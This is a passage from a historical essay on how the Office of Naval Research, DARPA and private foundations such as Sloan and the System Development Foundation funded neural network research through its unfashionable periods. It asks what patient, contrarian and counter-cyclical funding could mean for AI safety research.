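# Patient and counter-cyclical funders of unfashionable AI research

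## Why neural networks lost funding, and how research is paid for

Most of modern artificial intelligence (AI) rests on two methods, neural networks and reinforcement learning. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and their developers refine them with reinforcement learning. Yet for long stretches of the past sixty years, most experts thought neural networks were a dead end, and reinforcement learning was a small specialty. A few funders paid for some of the work anyway: the US Office of Naval Research, several private foundations, the Dalle Molle Foundation in Switzerland, the Canadian institute CIFAR and the province of Alberta. Their record bears on whether AI safety research could survive a fall in its own funding.

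A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. MIT News' *Explained*, a 2017 introduction to the subject, describes how a unit multiplies the number arriving over each connection by that connection's "weight" and adds up the results. The unit passes on the sum only if it exceeds a threshold. Training starts from random weights. The computer works through labeled examples, such as photographs marked "car" or "house", and adjusts the weights until pictures with the same label produce similar outputs, without anyone writing a rule for recognizing a car.

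Reinforcement learning uses no labeled answers. The program acts, receives a reward (say, +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it), and changes its behavior to make reward more likely. This is difficult because rewards come late. A player who loses a game of backgammon on the fortieth move may have made the decisive mistake on the twelfth, and the program has to work out which moves caused the loss. Reinforcement learning combines well with neural networks, which can store what the program has learned by trial and error.

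### The perceptron and the book of 1969

In the late 1950s the Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, the best known of the early neural networks, with money from the Office of Naval Research. The machine had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, a column by the computing historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM. The rival approach was symbolic AI, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. In 1969 Marvin Minsky of MIT, a leader of the symbolic camp, and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the limits of machines with one layer of adjustable weights.

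In a textbook example, a single unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, must fire only when exactly one input is on. No choice of weights and threshold works. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold *t*, and let the unit fire when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds *t*. It must stay silent when both inputs are off, so *t* ≥ 0. It must fire for either input alone, so *w*₁ > *t* and *w*₂ > *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and a final unit fires when the first fires and the second does not.

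The theorems were correct, and they applied to single-layer machines. Rosenblatt knew about these machines' limits. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a study based on interviews with the participants, notes that Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed fifteen open problems, including the lack of an efficient way to adjust the inner connections of a larger network. Rosenblatt also conceded that the simple perceptron sorted pictures by how much they overlapped, not by their shape, so after learning a square on the left of its field of view, it could not recognize the same square on the right.

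Minsky and Papert supplemented their theorems with an "intuitive judgement" that networks with more layers would fare no better, and readers mistook this guess for a proven result about neural networks in general. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the abilities of more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored. He was proved right during the 1970s and 1980s, when several groups independently discovered that they could train many-layered networks by backpropagation (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, *Nature*, 2015). The procedure starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error.

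How much damage the book did is disputed. MIT News repeats the "computer science lore" that Minsky and Papert killed the field, and Minsky once told an interviewer that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Olazaran's chronology does not fit that account. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of funding for its machine in 1966 and switched to symbolic robotics. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas. Marvin Denicoff, who managed AI funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. Growth in US science funding had slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 then limited military agencies to research with a direct military use. At a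 memorial tribute in 1971, a Cornell colleague blamed the amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's last grants.

The arguments in *Perceptrons* could have affected neural network research three years before the book was published, because Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s. Olazaran (1996) finds in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* that they had already hurt neural network research by the mid-1960s. He also attributes the rejection of the whole approach to the growing institutional power of symbolic AI. Papert later acknowledged that one motive for the book was to stop funding from being "dissipated" on neural networks. The most defensible reading is that the criticism helped to start the decline, tighter budgets deepened it, and the book made it very hard to reverse.

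It is less clear whether more money would have saved the field. Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* attributes the collapse to technical limits on scaling up the networks. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A commenter on the essay disagreed about the hardware, estimating that 1960s machines could have trained a network of some 20,000 weights, about the size of the well-known networks of the 1990s, if anyone had known how. A computer engineer replied that such hardware would have been far more expensive than ordinary programs. If the hardware was within reach, the missing piece in 1970 was a training method, and finding one depended more on giving a few people modest salaries and a lot of time than on building a bigger perceptron.

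Olazaran names twelve researchers, in a list not meant to be complete, who continued to work on neural networks and related topics through the 1970s. Relatively more of them were in Europe than in the early days, and many worked under the headings of neuroscience or psychology. The downturn was confined to neural networks, and AI as a whole was doing well. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh allows that the elite military-funded laboratories may have suffered. Still, the figures make it hard to describe the 1970s as an AI winter, a period when money and interest for AI fall sharply.

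### The decline of the 1990s

Neural networks returned in the 1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a demonstration of backpropagation in *Nature* in 1986, and by then symbolic AI was in trouble too. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, and the market collapsed toward the end of the decade. *Deep Nets* (2018), a review of neural networks in computer vision, links the revival partly to that disappointment. Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial check-reading machines.

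By then neural networks were going out of fashion again, though the decline has no sharp starting date. Haigh remembers them as a new and exciting subject for computer science students in the mid-1990s, while LeCun and colleagues write that by the end of the decade the machine-learning community had "largely forsaken" them. Researchers now favored the support vector machine, a method that finds the boundary separating two classes of examples with the widest possible margin.

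Researchers switched from neural networks to support vector machines for several reasons. Training a support vector machine is a problem with a single best solution, which standard methods find. A neural network is trained by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its error, and most experts expected this process to get stuck in a "poor local minimum", where no small change reduces the error even though it is still far above the lowest possible. They also doubted that a network could learn useful features from raw data with little built-in knowledge, and no one could explain what a trained network's weights meant.

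The fear that training would get stuck in hollows turned out to be mistaken. LeCun and colleagues report that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. In a landscape with many dimensions, the flat places are mostly saddle points, where some direction still leads down, and almost all of them lie at about the same height. The doubt about learning from raw data was wrong in principle but understandable at the time, since networks needed more examples and computing power than most researchers had. The complaint about opacity was fair, and trained networks are still hard to understand.

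Some evidence contradicted the consensus while it lasted. Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that support vector machines dominated many practical applications around 2000, but that neural networks won a feature-selection contest in 2003. Schmidhuber led a neural network group in Switzerland, so he is an interested party. Also in 2003, a network set a record error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, who set that record, wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that the most important practice was getting the largest possible training set. They enlarged their own by adding distorted copies of the digits.

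Interest in neural networks revived from about 2006. Graphics chips, designed for video games, soon let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster, and in 2009 a network set a record on a standard speech recognition test. Most computer vision researchers adopted neural networks only after AlexNet easily won the main image recognition contest in 2012. According to *Deep Nets*, almost all the basic ideas in many of the successful networks dated from the 1980s and 1990s, so the people who kept working through the lean years already had many of the ideas they needed and were partly waiting for faster computers.

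### The forms research money takes

Academic researchers depend heavily on project grants. A funder pays a set sum for a specific piece of work over a fixed period, usually after experts have judged the proposal, and the researcher has to apply again when the period ends. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field with such a grant, paying $7,500, mainly for summer salaries and expenses, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Where the applicant's peers judge the proposals, project grants tend to follow expert opinion closely, so researchers in a field that most experts have dismissed will find them hard to win.

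Base funding is renewable support spread over many researchers and not tied to one project. A professor can spend it on a question that a review panel would turn down, but each researcher receives only a modest amount.

An endowment is money invested so that the returns pay for work indefinitely. The payout rate is the share of its value spent each year, so at 5%, an endowment of $100 million pays out $5 million. If a market crash cuts its value to $80 million, the same rate yields $4 million, though many endowments have rules that spread such a fall over several years. An endowed chair is a smaller version, in which the returns on a gift to a university pay for a professorship. The professor's salary no longer depends on what reviewers think of the field, but students, staff and equipment usually need other funding.

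A spend-down foundation plans to give away all its money by a set date. With the same $100 million, it could spend $10 million a year for ten years even without investment returns, twice as much per year as the endowment, but it would then have no money left to give.

A reserve is money that a research organization holds back to cover its own costs when income falls. Managers usually count it in months or years of spending. A laboratory that costs $2 million a year and holds $1 million can last six months without a new grant.

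### Patient, contrarian and counter-cyclical

People who praise a funder for standing by neural networks often run together three qualities that can occur separately.

A patient funder supports the same people or question for many years without requiring early results. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was patient with symbolic AI. From the early 1960s it funded a few large laboratories without formal competitive review or promised deliverables. The National Research Council found that for the first 10 to 15 years the laboratories' leaders could regard the work as essentially free of immediate applications. But symbolic AI was not unpopular, and ARPA's money had helped to make it respectable.

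Contrarian funding supports work that most experts and other funders think is unpromising. It can be short-term. A one-year grant for a perceptron project in 1972 would have been contrarian, but its holder would have needed a new source of income in 1973.

Counter-cyclical funding rises, or at least holds steady, when other funding falls. It may be neither patient nor directed at unpopular ideas, as when a government raises its research budget for two years during a recession and lets review panels choose the projects as usual. Conversely, a foundation could back an unfashionable subject for twenty years and still halve its grants when the stock market drops.

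"Cycle" can refer to a field's popularity or to the wider economy, and money for a field can fall with either one. Neither decline in neural networks began in a recession. By the National Bureau of Economic Research's standard dating of American business cycles, the US economy grew without interruption from early 1961 to the end of 1969, the years in which Rosenblatt's generation lost its support. It grew again from March 1991 to March 2001, while support vector machines were displacing neural networks. The severe recession of December 2007 to June 2009 came as neural networks were recovering.

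Continued funding of neural networks in the 1970s or around 2000 is therefore good evidence of how a funder behaved when expert opinion turned against a subject, but much weaker evidence of what it would do in a financial crash. For each of the five cases, we need to establish how long the funder paid, what most experts thought of the work at the time, and how the funder's spending changed when other funding fell.

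## The Office of Naval Research: a military funder across several decades

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) is the oldest of the five funders. President Truman signed the law that created it on August 1, 1946. According to Naval Research Reviews (1986), the agency's own magazine, ONR was the first permanent federal agency to pay for basic research by civilians. The National Science Foundation (NSF), now a much larger funder of university research, was created in 1950.

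ONR worked through program officers, staff scientists who each oversaw a field and had considerable freedom to choose whose work to support. They usually gave universities modest, renewable contracts. Marshall Yovits, the officer responsible for Rosenblatt's funding, told Olazaran that ONR rarely backed big projects and that its programs "supported key scientists to get their work going". By the early 1980s many scientists were nostalgic for the postwar years, when agencies like ONR gave universities generous sums with almost no conditions. These scientists had benefited from the system, so their accounts were probably too favorable. But Yovits gave one concrete example of how few conditions ONR set. Rosenblatt had taken part in the peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, yet ONR funded him in a decade when even J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance.

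The program officers also took a broad view of what the Navy might need. Georg von Békésy, who won a Nobel Prize for discoveries about the mechanics of the inner ear, held an ONR contract at Harvard in the late 1940s and the 1950s, according to Naval Research Reviews' *Biological Neural Networks* (1991). Hearing research was clearly relevant to a navy that finds submarines by listening for them. Squid nerves had a looser connection to naval work, and no one expected them to be useful to ships soon, but ONR's magazine published *The Giant Squid and Nerve Research* (1958), by the MIT biologist Schmitt, three months after the Navy unveiled the perceptron.

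### Rosenblatt's money, 1957 to 1971

The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, Rosenblatt's employer, ran the perceptron project internally for more than a year before ONR began to support it in July 1957 (Rosenblatt, 1958). At that stage the project was mostly theory. Rosenblatt had calculated that a perceptron learning to tell squares from circles, with 100 intermediate units for each of the two possible answers, should after 100 examples of each shape correctly name a shape it had already seen 92% of the time and a new one 85% of the time. With unlimited training, both figures should settle at 88.7%. He tested the theory by simulating perceptrons on an IBM 704. He also predicted that a perceptron could learn to recognize types of aircraft and, with slight changes, speech.

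In July 1958 ONR and Rosenblatt presented the project to the press in Washington. A simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square lay on the left or the right of its field of view, and was right 97 times out of 100. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, write and "be conscious of its existence". Yovits defended the publicity, arguing that a government agency has to show the public what it is paying for to keep its funding. But the coverage also annoyed people at MIT, and Yovits complained that they decided ONR was "not sufficiently scientific" in choosing what to fund. Rosenblatt blamed the reporters, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". A program officer who backs work outside the mainstream needs public support to protect the budget, but seeking it through publicity can turn other scientists against the project.

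ONR also helped build a field around Rosenblatt. Yovits co-organized three conferences on "self-organizing" systems, in 1959, 1960 and 1962, which brought together much of the work then under way on neural networks and related ideas.

The grants were small. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, remembered awards of $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s, when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Richard O'Brien, who headed Rosenblatt's division at Cornell University, said at the 1971 memorial tribute that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier. O'Brien may have been adding up awards from several agencies, and may also have been including Rosenblatt's other projects, which ranged from experiments on transferring memories between rats to a method for detecting planets around other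 stars. Both men were speaking from memory, so Rosenblatt's total is uncertain.

ONR's enthusiasm faded during the 1960s. Yovits summed up the new attitude by saying that Rosenblatt's device "works in a simple way" but had no real future. Olazaran concludes that ONR went on paying for small projects, such as the memory research, but refused to fund the larger perceptron machines that Rosenblatt wanted to build. ONR did not usually fund big projects and, more importantly, its staff doubted that these machines would be useful. Olazaran could not establish exactly when the cut came. Rosenblatt kept working with what he had. In his last years he was filling a large room with equipment for a perceptron called Tobermory, named after the talking cat in a story by Saki. He hoped it would see a mouse, hear it squeak and say that it was a mouse.

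Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt also failed to win money from ARPA or NSF, so three agencies declined to pay for large perceptrons in the 1960s. Having several funders helps an unpopular researcher only if they judge the work differently, and by then opinion about neural networks had hardened everywhere. This weakens a common defense of the American system, in which many agencies fund science. Allan Bromley, science adviser to the first President Bush, told ONR's magazine in 1991 that if one agency turns down a good idea, another will probably find that the idea fits its mission.

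### What ONR kept after 1969

The limited evidence from the 1970s suggests that ONR largely withdrew from neural networks too. Thomas McKenna of ONR wrote a short history of the subject for the 1991 issue of Naval Research Reviews. He credits ONR with sponsoring much of the early work, including Rosenblatt's and Bernard Widrow's. He then describes how neural networks stalled in the late 1960s and government agencies, above all ARPA, spent many hundreds of millions of dollars on symbolic AI. He mentions no ONR neural network projects from the 1970s, although he had good reason to include them.

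Widrow's account also suggests that the Navy had not funded neural network research steadily since 1957. In February 1988 he wrote, in the overview to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), that various US agencies "have begun to fund neural network research at low levels". Widrow had been one of ONR's early grantees, and "begun" would be an odd word for him to choose if its funding had been continuous.

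ONR was not committed to neural networks over rival approaches, either. Minsky's early work at MIT drew on money from the Air Force and ONR, according to a history column in Communications of the ACM, so the Navy had helped pay for both sides of the perceptron dispute. Denicoff went on funding AI projects, sometimes jointly with ARPA. Backing rival approaches was a sensible hedge for an agency that could not know which would work, but it was not contrarian funding.

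ONR did keep funding research on real brains. David Hubel of Harvard, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on how the visual system is organized, was long associated with its biological programs and was still part of them in 1991. Research of this kind later influenced work on neural networks. James McClelland, one of the psychologists who revived that work, has said that experiments on single cells in the visual cortex of cats helped turn him against rule-based theories of the mind. The cells responded to lines in a continuous, context-dependent way that did not seem to follow clear rules.

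### Psychologists in San Diego

McClelland and David Rumelhart were psychologists at the University of California, San Diego. In the late 1970s each won an NSF grant to study how context affects the way people read letters. The same three strokes can look like one letter in one word and a different letter in another, and people recognize a letter faster inside a word than in a random string. Theories that treated the mind as a program with ordered steps had trouble explaining this, because if readers identify each letter before they look up the word, the word cannot affect how they see the letter.

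Rumelhart and McClelland built a small neural network with units for letters and units for words. The units passed signals to one another, so evidence for a word also counted as evidence for its letters. The results resembled those of experiments with people. Geoffrey Hinton was a visiting scholar in San Diego from 1978 to 1980 and returned for six months in 1982. He proposed a more radical design that represented a word only as a pattern of activity across many units, with no single unit standing for a letter or a word. He also suggested that Rumelhart treat the network's error as a quantity to minimize, and Rumelhart used this idea to derive the version of backpropagation that they published in 1986. That same year the group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes that set out the whole approach and became its standard text.

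In 2024 the three men received the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research that had large and unexpected benefits. The two accounts that accompanied the prize differ on ONR's role. *From Brain to Machine* (2024), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, dates the support from both NSF and ONR to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Golden Goose Award biography credits NSF for the late 1970s, along with the Sloan Foundation, which paid to bring Hinton and other young scientists together. It first mentions ONR in its account of the "mid to late 1980s".

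The difference matters for judging ONR because funding neural networks in 1980 went against the dominant view in both AI and psychology. By the second half of the decade they were in fashion, and Olazaran cites an estimate that the number of researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. If ONR arrived only in the middle of the decade, it helped finish the two volumes but took little risk. The dates may be compatible, since Stanford HAI may be describing when ONR's support started and the award biography when it mattered most. Neither account gives the size of the grants.

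On either dating, NSF's funding began at least as early as ONR's. This weakens the theory that only an agency with powerful program officers will fund unpopular ideas, because NSF relies heavily on outside reviewers. The most likely explanation is that Rumelhart and McClelland asked for money to study reading, so NSF assessed their proposals as psychology. McClelland told Stanford HAI that he "was never thinking about building an AI", and neither agency expected one.

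ONR had its own reasons to care about how people read and learn. Its 2004 web page *Cognitive, Neural, and Social S&T Division (Code 342)* explained that research on the mind helps the Navy select and train personnel and design equipment that people can operate without mistakes. ONR probably supported the San Diego group for similar reasons.

The recipients thought the funding was too small, whatever the total was. In 1986, according to a report that Olazaran quotes, a team led by Rumelhart and McClelland told DARPA (ARPA's name since 1972) and later NSF that neural networks had been seriously underfunded for at least a decade. They were asking for money at the time, but their complaint is consistent with what Widrow wrote two years later.

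### Lobsters, rats and sonar

By 1991 ONR had a program called Biological Intelligence, managed by Joel Davis. Davis wrote in Naval Research Reviews that biological systems contain design principles that could help solve otherwise intractable engineering problems. The researchers he supported worked on questions far removed from naval operations. Terrence Sejnowski and Stephen Lisberger studied how a monkey keeps an image steady on its retina while its head and body move, a problem that robots and self-driving vehicles also have to solve. Sejnowski was already well known for NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, pronouncing its training words with 95% accuracy and unfamiliar text with 78%.

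Allen Selverston, also in San Diego, studied the small group of nerve cells that move the teeth in a lobster's stomach. Different chemicals made the same cells, with the same anatomical wiring, produce different chewing rhythms. Selverston thought designers of artificial networks could use this principle to make their networks more flexible. The cover of the 1991 issue showed part of a chip based on a model of the sense of smell, which other researchers had derived from experiments on rats. ONR had paid for both the rat research and the hardware.

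This work has a much weaker connection to today's AI than the San Diego psychology does. Modern networks train by backpropagation, and McClelland says no one ever thought it was an accurate picture of how the brain works. ONR's leaders were still proud of the whole record. *Office of Naval Research contributions to neural networks and signal processing* (Miller, McKenna and Lau, 1992) summarized the agency's achievements and praised the Navy's "long-term support and resulting payoff". William Miller was the Chief of Naval Research, so this was the agency's assessment of itself. The article appeared in an ocean engineering journal and covered subjects including underwater sound detection, image analysis, fault diagnosis and chip design. Thirty-five years after Rosenblatt's first ONR contract, it also acknowledged that significant problems remained before neural networks would become widely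 available to the Navy.

Sonar was the clearest practical motive. Operators have to decide whether a brief underwater noise came from a submarine, a whale or a freighter, and neural networks are well suited to this kind of sorting. From September 1989 to March 1993, the Navy's research office paid the engineering firm Barron Associates to study networks that could detect and classify such sounds. The Navy's own laboratories were interested too. In *Experience with Neural Networks at Naval Ocean Systems Center*, Marchette and Priebe listed signal processing, image processing, planning and control among the possible applications their San Diego laboratory was exploring. They credited the revival of the field to John Hopfield, Stephen Grossberg and others outside the Navy.

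### DARPA arrives in 1988

DARPA had much more money than ONR and returned to neural networks much later. By one estimate cited by Olazaran, DARPA supplied about 75% of all AI funding in the United States between 1964 and 1974, and it had chosen to support symbolic AI. ONR's $50,000 grants were too small to make up for that.

DARPA's interest revived once the field was growing. In the summer of 1987, a neural network conference in San Diego drew almost 2,000 people. That same summer, Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager, asked a group of advisers to plan an initiative, and a call for position papers brought in almost 300. DARPA then commissioned a national study, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory managed from October 1987 to February 1988. Widrow directed it, Hubel sat on its steering committee, and an ONR scientist served on one of its panels, so DARPA was drawing on people whom the Navy had supported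 for years. The panels heard some 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman asked them to consider what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques could do the same things.

The outcome was a proposal for $390 million over eight years, or almost $50 million a year. Widrow had wanted five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year. Olazaran notes that defense budget cuts then caused problems for the program. Even this reduced sum was very large by ONR's standards. Adjusted for inflation, it would have paid for about seventy grants a year of the largest size that Denicoff remembered from the 1960s.

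DARPA had picked seven military applications, all complex sonar, radar or infrared systems, according to Swarthmore College's web page *Military Funding*. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that the first projects would concentrate on sonar signals, continuous speech and automatic target recognition. Researchers would compare neural networks with established statistical methods for speed, accuracy and cost, and DARPA would use the results to decide whether a long-term investment was wise.

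DARPA's program was neither contrarian nor patient. Craig Fields, the agency's deputy director of research, called it a gamble. Small networks performed poorly on small problems, and the agency was betting that large networks would perform well on large ones, although Fields admitted that the theory was "not good enough to support that statement". DARPA had allowed 28 months, but it took more than twenty years and far faster computers to confirm that the hunch was right.

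### Patience and the Navy's needs

ONR was patient about one broad question, what engineers can learn from brains. Davis edited issues of the agency's magazine on neural networks in 1985, 1991 and 1995 (Davis, 1995). In 2004, when most machine-learning researchers had abandoned neural networks, ONR still listed computational neuroscience as one of its cognitive division's three core programs, which aimed to discover new design principles by reverse-engineering the brain. Staff also stayed in their jobs for a long time, which made it easier to wait for results. Denicoff was there for about 25 years.

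The office was less patient with neural networks as a way to build intelligent machines, and Denicoff's philosophy helps to explain why. He believed that any funding program makes 80% or 90% of its progress within a few years, because the bright ideas come early and later progress is slow and difficult. Budgets seldom grow, so funding an exciting new field means cutting an older one. He had often heard researchers plead for one more year or one more million dollars. His argument is reasonable for most subjects, but it would have led a program officer to stop funding perceptrons in about 1965, and the training method they lacked did not become widely known until 1986.

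There is no sign that ONR increased its support when other funding fell. Its interest in perceptrons declined in the same years that growth in American science funding slowed and ARPA settled on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt lost support from several sources at once, when a counter-cyclical funder would have been most useful to him.

Military relevance explains some of ONR's choices well. A navy needs sonar, aircraft recognition, training and vehicles steered by sight, and these needs led ONR's officers toward hearing, vision and learning, which brains do well and symbolic programs did poorly. ONR therefore had a lasting reason to care about brain-like computing, whatever AI researchers thought of it. But almost any study of the nervous system, even one of squid nerves, could count as militarily relevant, so relevance does little to explain why Yovits and his colleagues chose to back Rosenblatt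 in particular.

Relevance mattered more when a researcher asked for a lot of money. Denicoff said Rosenblatt failed to attract large sums because he did "traditional science" and was not offering a big payoff in applications. The Mansfield Amendment then made relevance a condition for small projects too. ONR could still fund psychology after 1970, because the Navy has sailors to train, but a researcher like Rosenblatt with a general theory of perception would have found it harder to get funding. The Barron Associates contract of 1989 is an example of neural network research that fits a strict reading of the rule, because it had a named military problem and an end date.

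## Private foundations: System Development, Sloan and Gatsby

A private foundation answers to its trustees and the tax authorities. Its staff do not have to defend a budget before Congress or explain how a grant will help the Navy, so they are freer than ONR's program officers to back research that other funders dislike.

Three foundations with very different designs supported Geoffrey Hinton. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for a two-year visit to San Diego in 1978, as part of a temporary program. The System Development Foundation (SDF) gave him his first large grant in 1982 and closed six years later. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation set up a research unit in London in 1998 with Hinton as its first director, and still funds it. Following one researcher makes the designs easier to compare, but Hinton succeeded, and the people these foundations backed without result are much harder to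 trace.

### Sloan's visitors

The Sloan Foundation, a permanent foundation endowed by a former head of General Motors, began a temporary program in cognitive science in the late 1970s. The foundation wanted to start a new field by bringing together psychologists, linguists, computer scientists and others who studied the mind. Don Norman, the senior scientist in David Rumelhart's laboratory in San Diego, used some of the Sloan money to gather young researchers trained in computer science, physics and neuroscience.

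Hinton nearly missed the chance. He told the Golden Goose Award's biographer that he had dropped out of academia after writing his thesis. San Diego rejected his application, and he later accepted a job elsewhere. Two hours after that, San Diego called with an offer, and he changed his mind. Within nine months of arriving, he had helped organize two meetings in nearby La Jolla, one of them on "Associative Memory and Parallel Computation".

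Sloan was funding a growing field, cognitive science, rather than making a contrarian bet on neural networks. Most cognitive scientists thought about the mind in terms of symbols and rules. Neural networks benefited because Sloan let Norman choose the visitors, and he was already encouraging Rumelhart to look for alternatives. Sloan also gave Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski $62,000 for workshops in 1984 and 1985, and later $200,000, shared with another colleague, to study how the brain handles space.

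### A fortune from a software company

SDF's money came from Cold War military work. Stanford University Libraries' guide to its papers, *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records*, traces the foundation to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US government. In the 1950s RAND developed computer simulations to train air-traffic controllers for the Air Force. The business grew so quickly that in 1956 RAND split it off as a nonprofit, the System Development Corporation. For ten years the Air Force gave the corporation software contracts without competitive bidding. When this arrangement ended in 1966, the corporation's leaders decided to turn it into a for-profit company.

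Government officials worried that taxpayers had in effect paid to build the business. Under a 1969 compromise, a new commercial company took over the operations and contracts, while the old nonprofit changed its name to SDF and became the company's main shareholder. The trustees agreed to pay the Treasury $4 million, half the company's estimated value, and to spend the rest of the proceeds from the shares on research in the nonprofit's old fields within a limited time.

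Selling the shares took eleven years. The trustees tried to offer them to the public in 1972, 1973 and 1976, but called off the sale each time because the stock market was weak. The 1972 offering was due the day after President Nixon announced that the United States would resume bombing Hanoi. With its wealth tied up in unsold shares, SDF could give almost nothing apart from some gifts of stock to four institutions in 1974, so it could not support neural network researchers in the 1970s.

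In December 1980 the computer maker Burroughs bought a controlling interest. The sale added more than $60 million to the foundation's resources, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982).

SDF's spending was counter-cyclical in effect, though nobody had planned it that way. The US economy was in recession from July 1981 to November 1982, and the federal government was cutting research budgets. In January 1982 the Salk Institute (1982) sent SDF a five-year proposal for Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, to work on theories of the brain. In its covering letter, the institute argued that the cuts left such work little chance of government money, and that very few American foundations could appreciate its importance. Although applicants have every reason to make such claims, the cuts were real.

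### How SDF chose, and the telephone call

Charles Smith, from the Department of Energy, started as SDF's director of programs in 1981. He first arranged seminars where experts told the trustees about current research and who was already paying for it. The trustees wanted to complement other funders rather than compete with them. They settled on eight areas: information science, computational linguistics and speech, symbolic mathematics, robotics, neuroscience, human-machine interfaces, computer music and "non-Von Neumann computation". The last covered computers that depart from the usual design, in which a processor fetches instructions and data from a separate memory and works through them in order.

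SDF sent promising proposals to outside experts for confidential review, and from late 1982 the trustees relied on the experts' recommendations because the paperwork had become too technical for them. Two things probably offset the usual bias of expert review against unpopular ideas. A neural network counted as an unusual kind of computer, so Hinton's proposal fell into an area the trustees had already decided to support. The trustees also favored important projects that seemed unlikely to find money elsewhere. Smith sometimes helped researchers rewrite their proposals for the NSF or the Defense Department instead.

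By Hinton's account, he came to apply after a stranger telephoned one night in the 1980s and said, "You don't know me, but I know you." The caller, Smith, had been reading Hinton's papers and wanted to fund "long-range speculative research", particularly work that "either won't work or, if it does work, won't work for a long time". The Chronicle of Higher Education told the story in a 2015 profile of neural network researchers, and Slashdot's discussion page *The Believers* (2015) quotes it.

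This recollection was published more than thirty years after the event, and some of the details are wrong. The caller says he works for the System Development Corporation, which by then belonged to Burroughs, and Hinton wins $350,000, whereas Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a grant of $462,011. But the gist is plausible, because SDF's staff did sometimes approach researchers first, and Smith's remark is a fair, if joking, description of the trustees' policy. The call would not have secured the grant, because Hinton's proposal still had to go through the reviewers and the board.

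### What the neural network grants paid for

The grant ran for three years from October 1982, the month Hinton became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University after four posts in less than seven years. It funded research on how to organize computation in "massively parallel networks of neuron-like processors", a topic that left him room to change direction. In 1984 SDF added $61,709 for a small workshop and a Symbolics 3600, a computer designed for symbolic AI.

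Much of Hinton's work in these years was on the Boltzmann machine, a neural network he developed with Sejnowski. Each unit in it is either on or off, and the weighted sum of its inputs, *x*, determines only the probability that it is on, which is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)). Training has two phases. In the first, the computer fixes some of the units to match an example, lets the others switch on and off, and records how often each pair of connected units is on together. In the second, it lets the whole network run freely and records the same thing. It then changes each weight in proportion to the difference:

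Δ*w* ∝ (how often both units are on with examples) − (how often both are on when running freely)

After many rounds, the free-running network produces patterns like the examples. The rule is elegant because the change to each weight depends only on the two units it connects. It is also very slow, because the network must run for a long time in both phases before the frequencies settle.

SDF also funded backpropagation, the rival to Boltzmann machines. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), which set out the method, acknowledges SDF grants alongside a contract from ONR's personnel and training programs. That year Hinton gave up his place as an editor of *Parallel Distributed Processing* because he thought Boltzmann machines were the future, a decision he now calls "a big mistake". If SDF had asked him then which of the two methods to fund, he would have chosen Boltzmann machines. They were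 still worthwhile, and the committee that awarded Hinton the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics specifically cited them, according to UC San Diego's *Nobel Prize Winner Godfather of AI Geoffrey Hinton*.

### Fifteen million dollars for language

These sums were small by SDF's standards. In 1983 philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists founded the Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) at Stanford. Its first program was a four-year SDF-funded project led by the philosophers Jon Barwise and John Perry. doc.surf's *Stanford University centers and institutes*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, puts the initial grant at $15 million, about 32 times the size of Hinton's.

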